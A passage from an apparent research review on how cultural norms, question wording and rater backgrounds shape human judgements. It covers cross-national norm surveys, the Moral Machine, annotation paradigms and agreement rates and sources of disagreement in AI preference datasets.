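Leder and colleagues had everyone rate the same faces and paintings twice, so they could estimate how much the whole group's view of particular pictures shifted between sessions. These shifts accounted for at most 0.2% of the variance. This is limited evidence, because the raters were women students who did the same short task under the same conditions both times. A vendor could learn more by having raters judge the same pairs before and after several weeks of distressing work, while a comparison group spent those weeks on neutral material.

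## Surveys of propriety and taste across cultures

Leder and colleagues recruited their raters at a single university, so the private tastes they measured can't show how much taste depends on where a person grew up. Hume expected even good judges to disagree when their countries' manners differ. Since 2000, psychologists have asked tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries how appropriate various acts are, and their surveys give some idea of how much judgements differ between countries.

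### Everyday behaviour in different places

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 students and working people in 33 nations. They rated how appropriate each of 12 behaviours, such as arguing, crying, flirting or eating, is in each of 15 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview or a public park. They also answered six questions about how strict their country is, for example whether others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Gelfand calls a nation tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates more.

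Tight nations tended to have a history of dense population, scarce resources, territorial conflict or disease. They also tended to have more autocratic governments and more restricted media. Gelfand argues that people under threat need to coordinate and therefore punish deviance more. The data fit this account, but these conditions often occur together, so a comparison of 33 nations can't easily separate their effects.

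Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, repeated much of this survey in 2023 and 2024 with 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 15 behaviours in each of ten situations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The convenience samples had an average age of 27. Only 61% of participants passed the attention checks, but excluding the rest hardly changed the main results.

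People in different societies largely agreed on which acts are more appropriate than others, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed about what is wrong with an act. They tended to see kissing in a job interview as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as senseless. The researchers split the societies in half by moral values and compared how often people in each half named each objection. Across the 150 combinations of act and situation, the frequencies in the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

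Societies differed in how much weight they gave these objections. To predict the differences, Eriksson and colleagues used nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Where people put care for individuals above loyalty, authority and purity, they rated everyday behaviour as more appropriate overall and were especially tolerant of vulgarity, but were comparatively strict about inconsiderate acts. Scores on the dilemmas, with higher scores meaning more priority for care, ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The overall rating rose by 0.28 points for each one-unit increase in score, so the predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.9 points on the six-point scale.

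If the same is true of chatbot replies, raters in two countries could agree that the blunt reply to the mourner is inconsiderate and still disagree about whether that makes it the worse reply. Asking them only which reply they prefer would not reveal the agreement.

In 22 societies with data from both surveys, overall ratings rose by only 0.03 points in about twenty years, so the increase in permissiveness mentioned in the paper's title is tiny. Particular behaviours changed more. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average, while ratings fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. People became stricter about vulgar behaviour, although the researchers had expected them to become more tolerant of it.

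Eriksson and colleagues call these changes highly consistent across societies, citing a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. But alpha rises with the number of societies, and with 22 of them, 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.42 between the changes in one society and those in another. Some of that agreement may come from the method, because participants in the first survey rated every combination and those in the second rated a random selection.

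### What to do when someone breaks a norm

People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about how to respond. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) presented ten scenarios to 22,863 people, mostly students. In some, a person did something out of place, such as singing in a library or wearing headphones at a funeral, and in others, someone reacted harshly to another person's behaviour. For each scenario, participants rated the act and four responses to it: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

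| Response | Correlation with how appropriate the act was, average within countries | Correlation with median income, across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Angry remark | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | −0.67 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Doing nothing | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Physical confrontation | – | −0.67 |

The first column shows that almost everywhere, the worse people thought an act was, the more they approved of an angry remark, gossip or avoidance, and the less they approved of doing nothing. But the response with the highest average rating was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31.

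The second column shows that people in richer countries approved less of physical confrontation and more of gossip. Richer countries also tend to have more gender equality and more liberal views on matters such as divorce, and these predicted the ratings about as well as income did, so the survey can't show which of them matters. Whatever the cause, if a user asks a chatbot what to do about a rude colleague, raters from different countries may agree that the colleague was rude but prefer different advice.

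### Differences between countries and between people

These surveys mostly compare national averages. A difference between averages can be real and still say little about any one person, because people within a country also differ. Researchers express the balance as an intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

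Gelfand reports a value of 0.13 for the six questions about strictness, which means 13% of the variation lay between nations and 87% lay between people in the same nation, including any momentary error in their answers. The figure does not cover the ratings of behaviour.

The national averages were nevertheless very reliable. With about 207 people per nation, the reliability of an average is (207 × 0.13) / (1 + 206 × 0.13), or 0.97. So a survey can rank nations dependably even if nationality is a weak guide to individuals. Suppose one nation is a standard deviation tighter than the average nation and another is a standard deviation looser. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the tighter nation would report stricter norms than a random person from the looser one only about 71% of the time.

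Gelfand also reports high agreement within nations, at 0.85 on another measure, which compares the spread of answers with the spread expected if people answered at random. The two results are compatible because people's answers can be far from random and also similar in every nation.

In a 2021 survey, Eriksson and colleagues found much smaller differences between students and non-students in the same country, and between cities, than between countries. This is good evidence that the national averages don't depend heavily on whom the researchers recruited. It doesn't show that individuals agree, because the comparison is again between averages.

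A developer who recruits raters in more countries can therefore change the average label on questions where norms differ. Treating each country as having one opinion would discard most of the disagreement, at least if preference labels resemble Gelfand's strictness questions. Datasets in which people from several countries label AI text allow a more direct test.

### How translation and scale use can look like culture

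A translated questionnaire can create a difference between countries that has nothing to do with their norms. Suppose one language's word for "appropriate" is closer in meaning to "permitted". Its speakers may give a blunt reply to a mourner a high rating because nothing forbids it, even if they find it as tactless as everyone else does. They all answer the same altered question, so recruiting more of them only makes the false difference look more certain.

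Researchers usually check survey translations by back-translation, in which one translator produces the new version and another translates it back into the original language for comparison. Eriksson and colleagues did this for the 30 languages of their 2021 survey. Back-translation catches plain mistakes, but it can easily miss a word that is slightly stronger or weaker than "appropriate", because the second translator may still translate it as "appropriate". A better check would be to assign bilingual people at random to one version or the other and compare their ratings.

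Researchers can also test whether a scale relates to the underlying attitude in the same way everywhere, a property called measurement invariance. In the 2025 survey, Eriksson and colleagues found that the nine dilemmas measured a single dimension across societies but that some items were biased in particular societies. They therefore advise caution in comparing societies' scores.

Differences in how people use the rating scale cause a similar problem. If generous raters are especially common in one country, that country will look permissive. The 2021 survey corrected for this by raising or lowering all of a person's ratings by the same amount, so that everyone had the same average across the 50 ratings. This removes differences in generosity, but it would also remove any real tendency to approve of more things.

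The adjustment also creates relationships between ratings, as the researchers acknowledge. Once everyone has the same average, a higher rating for one response forces lower ratings elsewhere. If countries' ratings of the act and the four responses were unrelated and varied equally, any two of the five would correlate at −1/4 after the adjustment. The analysis also roughly holds constant the ratings of the act and of doing nothing, which would strengthen the correlation between any two of the remaining three to −1/2. The actual correlations among angry remarks, avoidance and gossip were −0.27, −0.50 and −0.57, so the adjustment could account for much of the apparent trade-off between them.

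The original adjustment pushes correlations downwards, but this is a poor explanation for the stronger correlation of −0.72 between approval of gossip and approval of physical confrontation, because only two of the 50 ratings concerned physical confrontation. The researchers also tried subtracting each country's rating for doing nothing, which pushes the correlations upwards, and found much the same cultural pattern. The contrast between gossip and physical confrontation is therefore probably real.

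The 2025 analysis used ratings without this adjustment, so part of the 0.9-point gap between the extremes could reflect a habit of giving high ratings. But that habit wouldn't explain why the same societies were comparatively strict about inconsiderate acts, since it would raise the ratings of all acts alike. A habit of using the ends of the scale wouldn't explain this either, since it should make people harsher about vulgar acts too.

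Asking raters to choose between two replies removes the effect of generous scoring, but translation can still affect their choices because "better" and "more helpful" may not mean the same thing in each language.

### Intentions, accidents and runaway cars

Moral judgements might vary less than manners, as Smith believed. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested one possible universal rule, that intentions affect how people judge an act, in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They read short stories about theft, injury, poisoning and broken food taboos to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, and varied whether the person in the story acted on purpose. People in every society took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree. But acting on purpose affected judgements a great deal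 in Los Angeles and hardly at all on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts, so the result doesn't mean that some peoples don't understand intentions. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe such a context in Madagascar, where people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. The same people readily distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs in other cases, and they understand the distinction in this one. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what would become of society if such things happened. If a survey asks only how bad an act was, answers could differ because some people were thinking about blame and others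 about the consequences for society.

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports substantial support, from five small-scale and two large-scale societies, for the prediction that people condemn an act less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. A rater's verdict on an act may therefore depend on whether they imagine it happening in their own town.

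In the Moral Machine experiment, published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They made almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the strength of these preferences. People in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less. People in a Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries, favoured humans over pets less strongly. People in individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

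Visitors to the site chose to take part, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, male and college-educated. With forty million decisions, the estimates of these visitors' preferences are very precise, but the size of the sample doesn't make it representative of each country. The bias may also differ between countries, since a young man with internet access is less typical of some populations than others. Clustering methods produce groups from any set of averages, so the three clusters don't show that people within each one think alike.

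### Whether people expect others to share their taste

Kant claimed that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola et al., 2019) tested whether ordinary people think this way. The 2,392 participants, from 19 countries, named something they found very beautiful and imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that just one of the two people was correct. Another 41% said both were correct, and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

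The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. The regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both were correct, while in South America 69% said neither was. This difference could come from how people think about taste or from how "correct" was translated into each language.

The wording has a weakness, because two people who report what they *find* beautiful don't contradict each other. Cova and colleagues tested this in the United States by comparing a dispute about a painting with a dispute about whether a distant tower is round, both phrased as personal impressions. For the tower, 70% said one person was correct and the other was not, compared with 13% for the painting. When a new group read about people who said the painting "is" or "is not" beautiful, the figure for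 the painting rose to 23%. The wording matters, but most people still didn't think one side had to be wrong.

Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, reply that the survey measured the wrong thing. Philosophers already knew that people *say* there is no disputing about taste, and the puzzle is that the same people argue about films, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. People's beliefs about their judgements may not match how they make them. Contesi and colleagues compare them to employers who sincerely reject racism but overlook applicants with names that sound Black.

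They are right that a question about correctness can't settle how people behave. But arguing about a film doesn't prove that people secretly believe one side is mistaken. As Cova and colleagues point out, people may argue to change each other's attitudes, or to get someone to notice what they noticed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to study actual arguments and see, for example, whether people stop once they find that their tastes differ.

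The survey suggests that many raters who choose the gentle reply in preference data don't mean that everyone ought to choose it. Other people may still share their preference, just as people partly agree when they rate faces.

### Stories and the people they are about

Two studies from 2026 use material closer to what raters judge. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, machine-translated each into all 14 languages, and asked three people per version to write the story's moral. They then used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals written for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, an increase that chance could explain (p = 0.054).

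In a second experiment, readers chose between two morals for a story. They strongly preferred morals written for that story over morals written for another one, and slightly preferred morals by people who shared their country and language. All the morals had gone through the same stages of machine translation, so clumsy translation of the foreign ones probably doesn't explain the slight preference for local morals. Readers also preferred morals by the language model GPT-4o to human ones in every comparison, and this preference was stronger than the one for local morals.

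Wu and Piper argue that translation should affect everyone in a language group alike, because they all read the same text. But such an effect could be mistaken for a cultural difference. They also compared people who read an original summary with people who read a translation, and found no difference in the similarity of the morals they wrote. That check is weak because each language had only one original, which leaves just 42 pairs of morals written by readers of an original.

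Even members of one community may disagree about what suits it. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities rate AI-generated illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each person scored about 40 stories, all set in their own community, from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted its culture. Some objections were about propriety. One Xichangana rater from Mozambique said nobody would wear a hat to a medical appointment, because it shows a lack of respect.

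Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was good among the Hausa raters (0.81), moderate among the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu raters (0.60 to 0.63) and poor among the Xichangana raters (0.33). All the raters had practised on 20 stories for a week and discussed their disagreements, so untrained raters might agree less.

Ochieng and colleagues attribute the low Xichangana figure to a narrow range of scores, since the raters thought nearly all the stories were bad and gave them an average of 24.5. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this community has less of a common standard. Agreement also falls when raters judge equally attractive faces, as in Hönekopp's study. The correlation is the variance between stories divided by the total variance. Suppose the variance due to disagreement is 50 in each of two communities. If the stories' quality has a standard deviation of 5 points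 in the first, the correlation is 25 / (25 + 50), or 0.33. If it has a standard deviation of 14.6 points in the second, the correlation is 213 / (213 + 50), or 0.81, even though raters in both communities would differ by the same number of points on a typical story.

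## Experiments that change the question put to raters

In the surveys, people from different countries answered the same question. A developer may also need labels collected for one question to be valid for another, for example when it uses records of what people disliked to train a model that enforces a rule.

Suppose someone comments under a news video, "Anyone who voted for him is too stupid to cross a road." Tom isn't offended, so he says no when a researcher asks, "Does this offend you?" He says yes to "Would it offend others?" because he has relatives who voted for the man. The website bans abuse that targets people for a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion. Tom says no to "Does it break this rule?" because voting for a politician isn't a protected characteristic. Maya finds the comment offensive, so she would answer yes, yes and no. If the website banned all insults,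 both would change only their third answer.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, came close to collecting all three kinds of label for the same items. They recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 images that AI systems had generated from written prompts. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found about 50 of the images and how harmful they thought others would find them. Raters trained in a safety policy had already labelled the same images safe or unsafe.

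Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the same ratings and found that raters consistently gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, though the gap varied between demographic groups. One image showed a sleeping man with red paint over him. A rater commented that some people could see it as violent, but the description made clear it was paint.

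Raters from different groups also differed less when they predicted other people's reactions than when they reported their own. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for their own reactions and 0.52 for their predictions, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters, the corresponding probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53. In Leder and colleagues' study, raters' answers were likewise less individual when they predicted other people's taste.

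The raters' predictions were too high on average if "others" meant the rest of the panel, whose own scores were lower. But some raters may have been thinking of the general public, or of anyone who might conceivably be upset. The comparison with the policy labels is even weaker. Rastogi and colleagues report that their raters' views differed considerably from the policy verdicts, but they had favoured images on which the earlier verdicts were split, so conflicts were more likely than for ordinary images. In part of the analysis, they also kept only the higher of each rater's two scores. Raters tended to score harm to others higher, so this often replaced a rater's own reaction with a prediction of other people's.

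### Inviting or excluding raters' own views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone collecting labels should decide in advance whether to survey raters' own beliefs (the descriptive approach) or have raters apply one belief set out in written guidelines (the prescriptive approach). In their view, labels collected without this decision neither represent a range of opinion nor follow one standard consistently.

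To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 UK-based raters into three groups. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were difficult ones, on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
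| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters. Kappa can rise simply because labels become less lopsided, but that didn't happen in this experiment. The two agreement figures imply chance agreement of about 67% for the first group, 71% for the second and 68% for the third, so the second group's labels were slightly more lopsided than the others. That by itself would have lowered kappa.

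The third group shows that asking raters to apply criteria isn't enough. Its raters were given a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members, yet they agreed with each other no more than raters giving their personal views did. There was also no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts their raters disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions. A developer who defines "helpful" in one sentence may therefore collect raters' own reactions but record them as applications of that definition.

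A kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can get 20 people to give nearly the same answers. It doesn't show that the guidelines are good, since a rule that counted every post with a question mark as hateful would also produce nearly perfect agreement. It also doesn't prove that raters applied the guidelines as intended, because they could all have misread a passage in the same way. Their feelings about the posts may not have changed either. A rater can correctly mark a post as permitted and still find it hateful, and many of the people who later read it may too.

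Low agreement is also not always a sign of poor ratings. Röttger and colleagues consider agreement a useful, if noisy, measure of quality when raters apply a rule, but at best a measure of how subjective the question is when raters give their own views. The first group's agreement of 0.20 could come from careful raters with different opinions or from careless raters.

Raters need judgement to apply even detailed rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' verdicts on whether someone broke a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. Two raters who know that a park bans vehicles could still disagree about whether an ambulance breaks the rule, if one goes by the wording and the other by the purpose.

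### Judging facts and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether rule violations can be worked out from people's answers to factual questions. For a rule banning fried food, the question would be whether a meal contains fried food. They used four invented rules and selected 2,000 items for each. An item violated a rule if it had any of three features.

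| Items | Features that break the rule | Extra violations implied by the factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of outfits, for an office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Photos of meals, for a school | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
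| Photos of dogs, for a block of flats | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Comments, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each item, 20 people answered the factual question by marking which of the three features were present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one. Another 20 people read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. With all four rules, the factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgements did, although logically the two methods should give the same result.

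Some differences ran the other way and partly cancel out in these averages. Regardless of direction, the share of people finding a violation differed by about 10 points for outfits and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. It was significant for 63% of the meals on which the factual answers were divided.

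Part of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the three features. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, independently, they will make at least one false report in 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³). Someone who judges the whole item at once has only one chance to make that mistake. But this can't be the full explanation, because when each feature was considered separately, people who had read the rule were still less likely to report it for 11 of the 12 features.

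Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed only because people with the rule knew more about the setting. They told a third group the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, but withheld the rule. This group's answers also differed significantly from the direct verdicts. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

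The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is harmless in a description, but in a ruling it could force the owner out of their home. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the stakes. It also compared different groups of people, so it can't measure how often one person would contradict themselves.

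The researchers then trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the direct verdicts, and tested both against direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20–40% noise was added to the training labels or 50–95% of the data was removed. For forum comments, switching a small language model to direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by 2.1%. This comparison is rough because results for comments varied a lot.

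Accuracy in these tests means matching people's direct verdicts, so a school that wanted its ban on fried food enforced to the letter might prefer the stricter model.

The experiment bears on own-reaction labels only by analogy, because raters did not have to say whether they liked an outfit or felt insulted by a comment. Both groups judged the item, one for its features and the other against a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues even count both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, since deciding whether a post is hateful is a judgement about a (subjective) fact, not a ruling on whether to allow it. In the experiment, answers to one question failed to settle another even though a simple rule connected them. No such rule connects "I prefer the gentle reply" with "the gentle reply meets the standard", so there is less reason to expect that the first can be converted into the second. The experiment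 does not show how large the error would be, or in which direction.

A more direct test changed the wording of a preference question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two theories of how people choose between two stretches of behaviour. In the first, people add up the rewards collected in each stretch. In the second, they consider how far each stretch fell short of the best available decisions. The researchers worded one question to favour the first theory, another to favour the second, and a third to favour neither. A reward function learned from answers to a question favouring one theory, and using that theory, led to near-optimal behaviour more often than one learned from answers to the neutral question. So a developer's assumptions about how raters choose work better if the question encourages raters to choose that way.

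### Predicting political opponents' reactions

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) compared people's predictions of what would offend other political groups with those groups' own reactions. The researchers collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 Americans judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Each person reported whether the comment offended them and predicted whether it would offend each of the other two groups. The researchers call these predictions "vicarious offence".

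For the 1,110 comments on general topics, they took the majority answer within each group and compared predictions with actual reactions. The last column below uses the predictors' own reactions instead of their predictions.

| Group | Predictors | Kappa, predictions against the group's reactions | Kappa, predictors' own reactions against the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 |
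| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the hardest to predict. In the last column, predictions matched a group's reactions with an average kappa of 0.39, and the predictors' own reactions matched the group's equally well. This suggests that asking people to imagine their opponents' feelings improved agreement very little compared with asking for their own.

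Some of the Democrats' apparent inaccuracy comes from disagreement among the Republicans whose judgements they were predicting. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, report that Krippendorff's alpha among Republicans judging for themselves was only 0.139 across the whole dataset. The formula used for the reliability of Gelfand's national averages gives the average of six such raters a reliability of (6 × 0.139) / (1 + 5 × 0.139), or 0.49, so even a second panel of six Republicans would match the first only moderately. The formula applies to averages and not to majority votes, so 0.49 is a rough guide, but it makes the Democrats' 0.37 look less like a failure to understand Republicans.

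For the 600 comments about abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57. But their predictions had almost no relation to what Democrats said offended them, with kappas of −0.05 and 0.00. As Weerasooriya and colleagues point out, raters can agree about a group and still be wrong about it. A developer who measured only the agreement among these predictions would have thought the labels were fairly good.

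The zeros may have another explanation, because Democrats' own reactions to these comments also had almost no relation to anyone else's, including the automatic classifiers'. Democrats may have reacted in their own way, but the same figures would result if their answers were mostly noise or if they gave nearly every comment the same label. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how well Democrats agreed with one another specifically on the abortion comments.

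Pandita and colleagues found that Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting others' judgements than when giving their own. This fits the narrower group differences in the image ratings. People asked about "others" or "Democrats" may rely on a shared idea of how those people think, which would raise agreement whether or not the idea is accurate.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked raters to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 members of each group, separate from these raters, had already judged the comments for themselves. The raters tended to guess too low, and they did worse for groups other than their own, especially when women predicted men. But in the image study, people thought others would see more harm than they saw themselves. The wording may partly explain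 the difference, since "others" can bring to mind the person most likely to be upset, whereas estimating a percentage also means counting the people who wouldn't mind.

Amin and colleagues found that, for estimating what women find toxic, one estimate from a language model was more accurate than one person's estimate and about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. An average of so few answers can still be far off. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of four answers has an expected squared error of 0.24 / 4 = 0.06, and the square root of that gives a typical error of about 24 percentage points. The model's estimate could be useful to a developer who would otherwise pay for only a few labels per item, but it is a poor substitute for 50 labels.

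Models also did worse in some cases when they reasoned before answering. According to Amin and colleagues, reasoning shifted them from predicting how people would react, as they had been asked to do, towards checking the comment against a standard. Röttger's third group also seems to have answered a different question from the one asked, giving personal opinions in place of rule labels.

### The same label for different reasons

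Two raters can also give the same label but differ in a way that would appear only in their answers to the next question. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge 500 short moral cases and give reasons. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority's label in 88.9% of cases.

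In one case, a person who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. If "stole" were changed to "borrowed", someone who thought the excuse irrelevant should still reject it, but someone who rejected it because stealing is wrong would no longer have that reason. Agreement on the first case is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the second.

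The pattern was common in cases about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

But people didn't share many reasons with one another either. Where judges could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one person picks harm and disrespect and another picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For duties and excuses, it was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. So most of the mismatch between people and models in these choices would remain if another person replaced the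 model. The models' consistent lean towards certain reasons is stronger evidence that they differ from people.

The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and developers have since released newer models. The reasons that models and people state may also not be what produced their labels. Wang and colleagues argue that instructions influence the moral reasons raters express, so some reasons may come from the form the raters are filling in.

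In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters also marked whether they had chosen a reply because it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful, or for some other reason. The link between the reason and whether raters agreed on the better reply fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Such broad categories would miss much of what divides people over the replies to the mourner. Two raters could both choose the blunt reply as "more helpful", one because it lists what to do and the other because it doesn't offer sympathy from a machine. If the developer added a warm opening sentence to that reply, the first rater might still choose it, but the second might not.

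## Disagreement in datasets with many raters

Raters can choose the same reply for different reasons, and when they choose different replies, the labels don't show why. Researchers have therefore turned to large datasets that keep each person's label, so they can examine what raters disagree about and whether raters' backgrounds predict their answers.

### Agreement rates since 2022

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data made the same choice about 73% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI kept out of training, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. In its 2022 work on an AI assistant, Anthropic found that its crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. If each reply in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46, 0.54 and 0.26.

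The data Anthropic released can't be used to measure how often raters disagree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that it has one rater per prompt, with 115 people making 169,352 comparisons, an average of almost 1,500 each. If the bereavement pair had been included, the data would contain one person's choice and no sign that two in five people would have chosen differently.

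Agreement is not clearly higher in newer datasets. The highest rate, nearly 80%, comes from *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically. Its raters judged 300 pairs of replies, each pair written by two different language models, and could declare a tie. The paper gives 60–75% agreement for comparison. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports kappas of only 0.27 and 0.39 for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached 0.40. These three kappas give partial credit for near misses, so the comparison with 2022 is rough.

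Agreement depends on the items as well as the raters. When one model is much stronger than the other, many pairs have an obvious winner and raters agree more, as Hönekopp's raters did when the faces differed greatly in attractiveness. Some disagreement also comes from people changing their own answers. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices three days later. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of the pairs. They were more consistent than people, but not necessarily better judges, because models trained on similar text may all rate the same features highly.

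### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined individual pairs of replies to find out what divides raters. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs and said whether the better reply was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between the scores. They called preferences "diverging" if raters favoured opposite replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

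The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
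| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One example of task underspecification is a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one reply the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it printed the program's command prompt and asked what came next. Response style differed between two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Raters also disagreed about refusals when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and only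 one reply offered any. In an example of an error, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group of integers, and the model recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Some raters miss such mistakes, and others notice them but mind them less.

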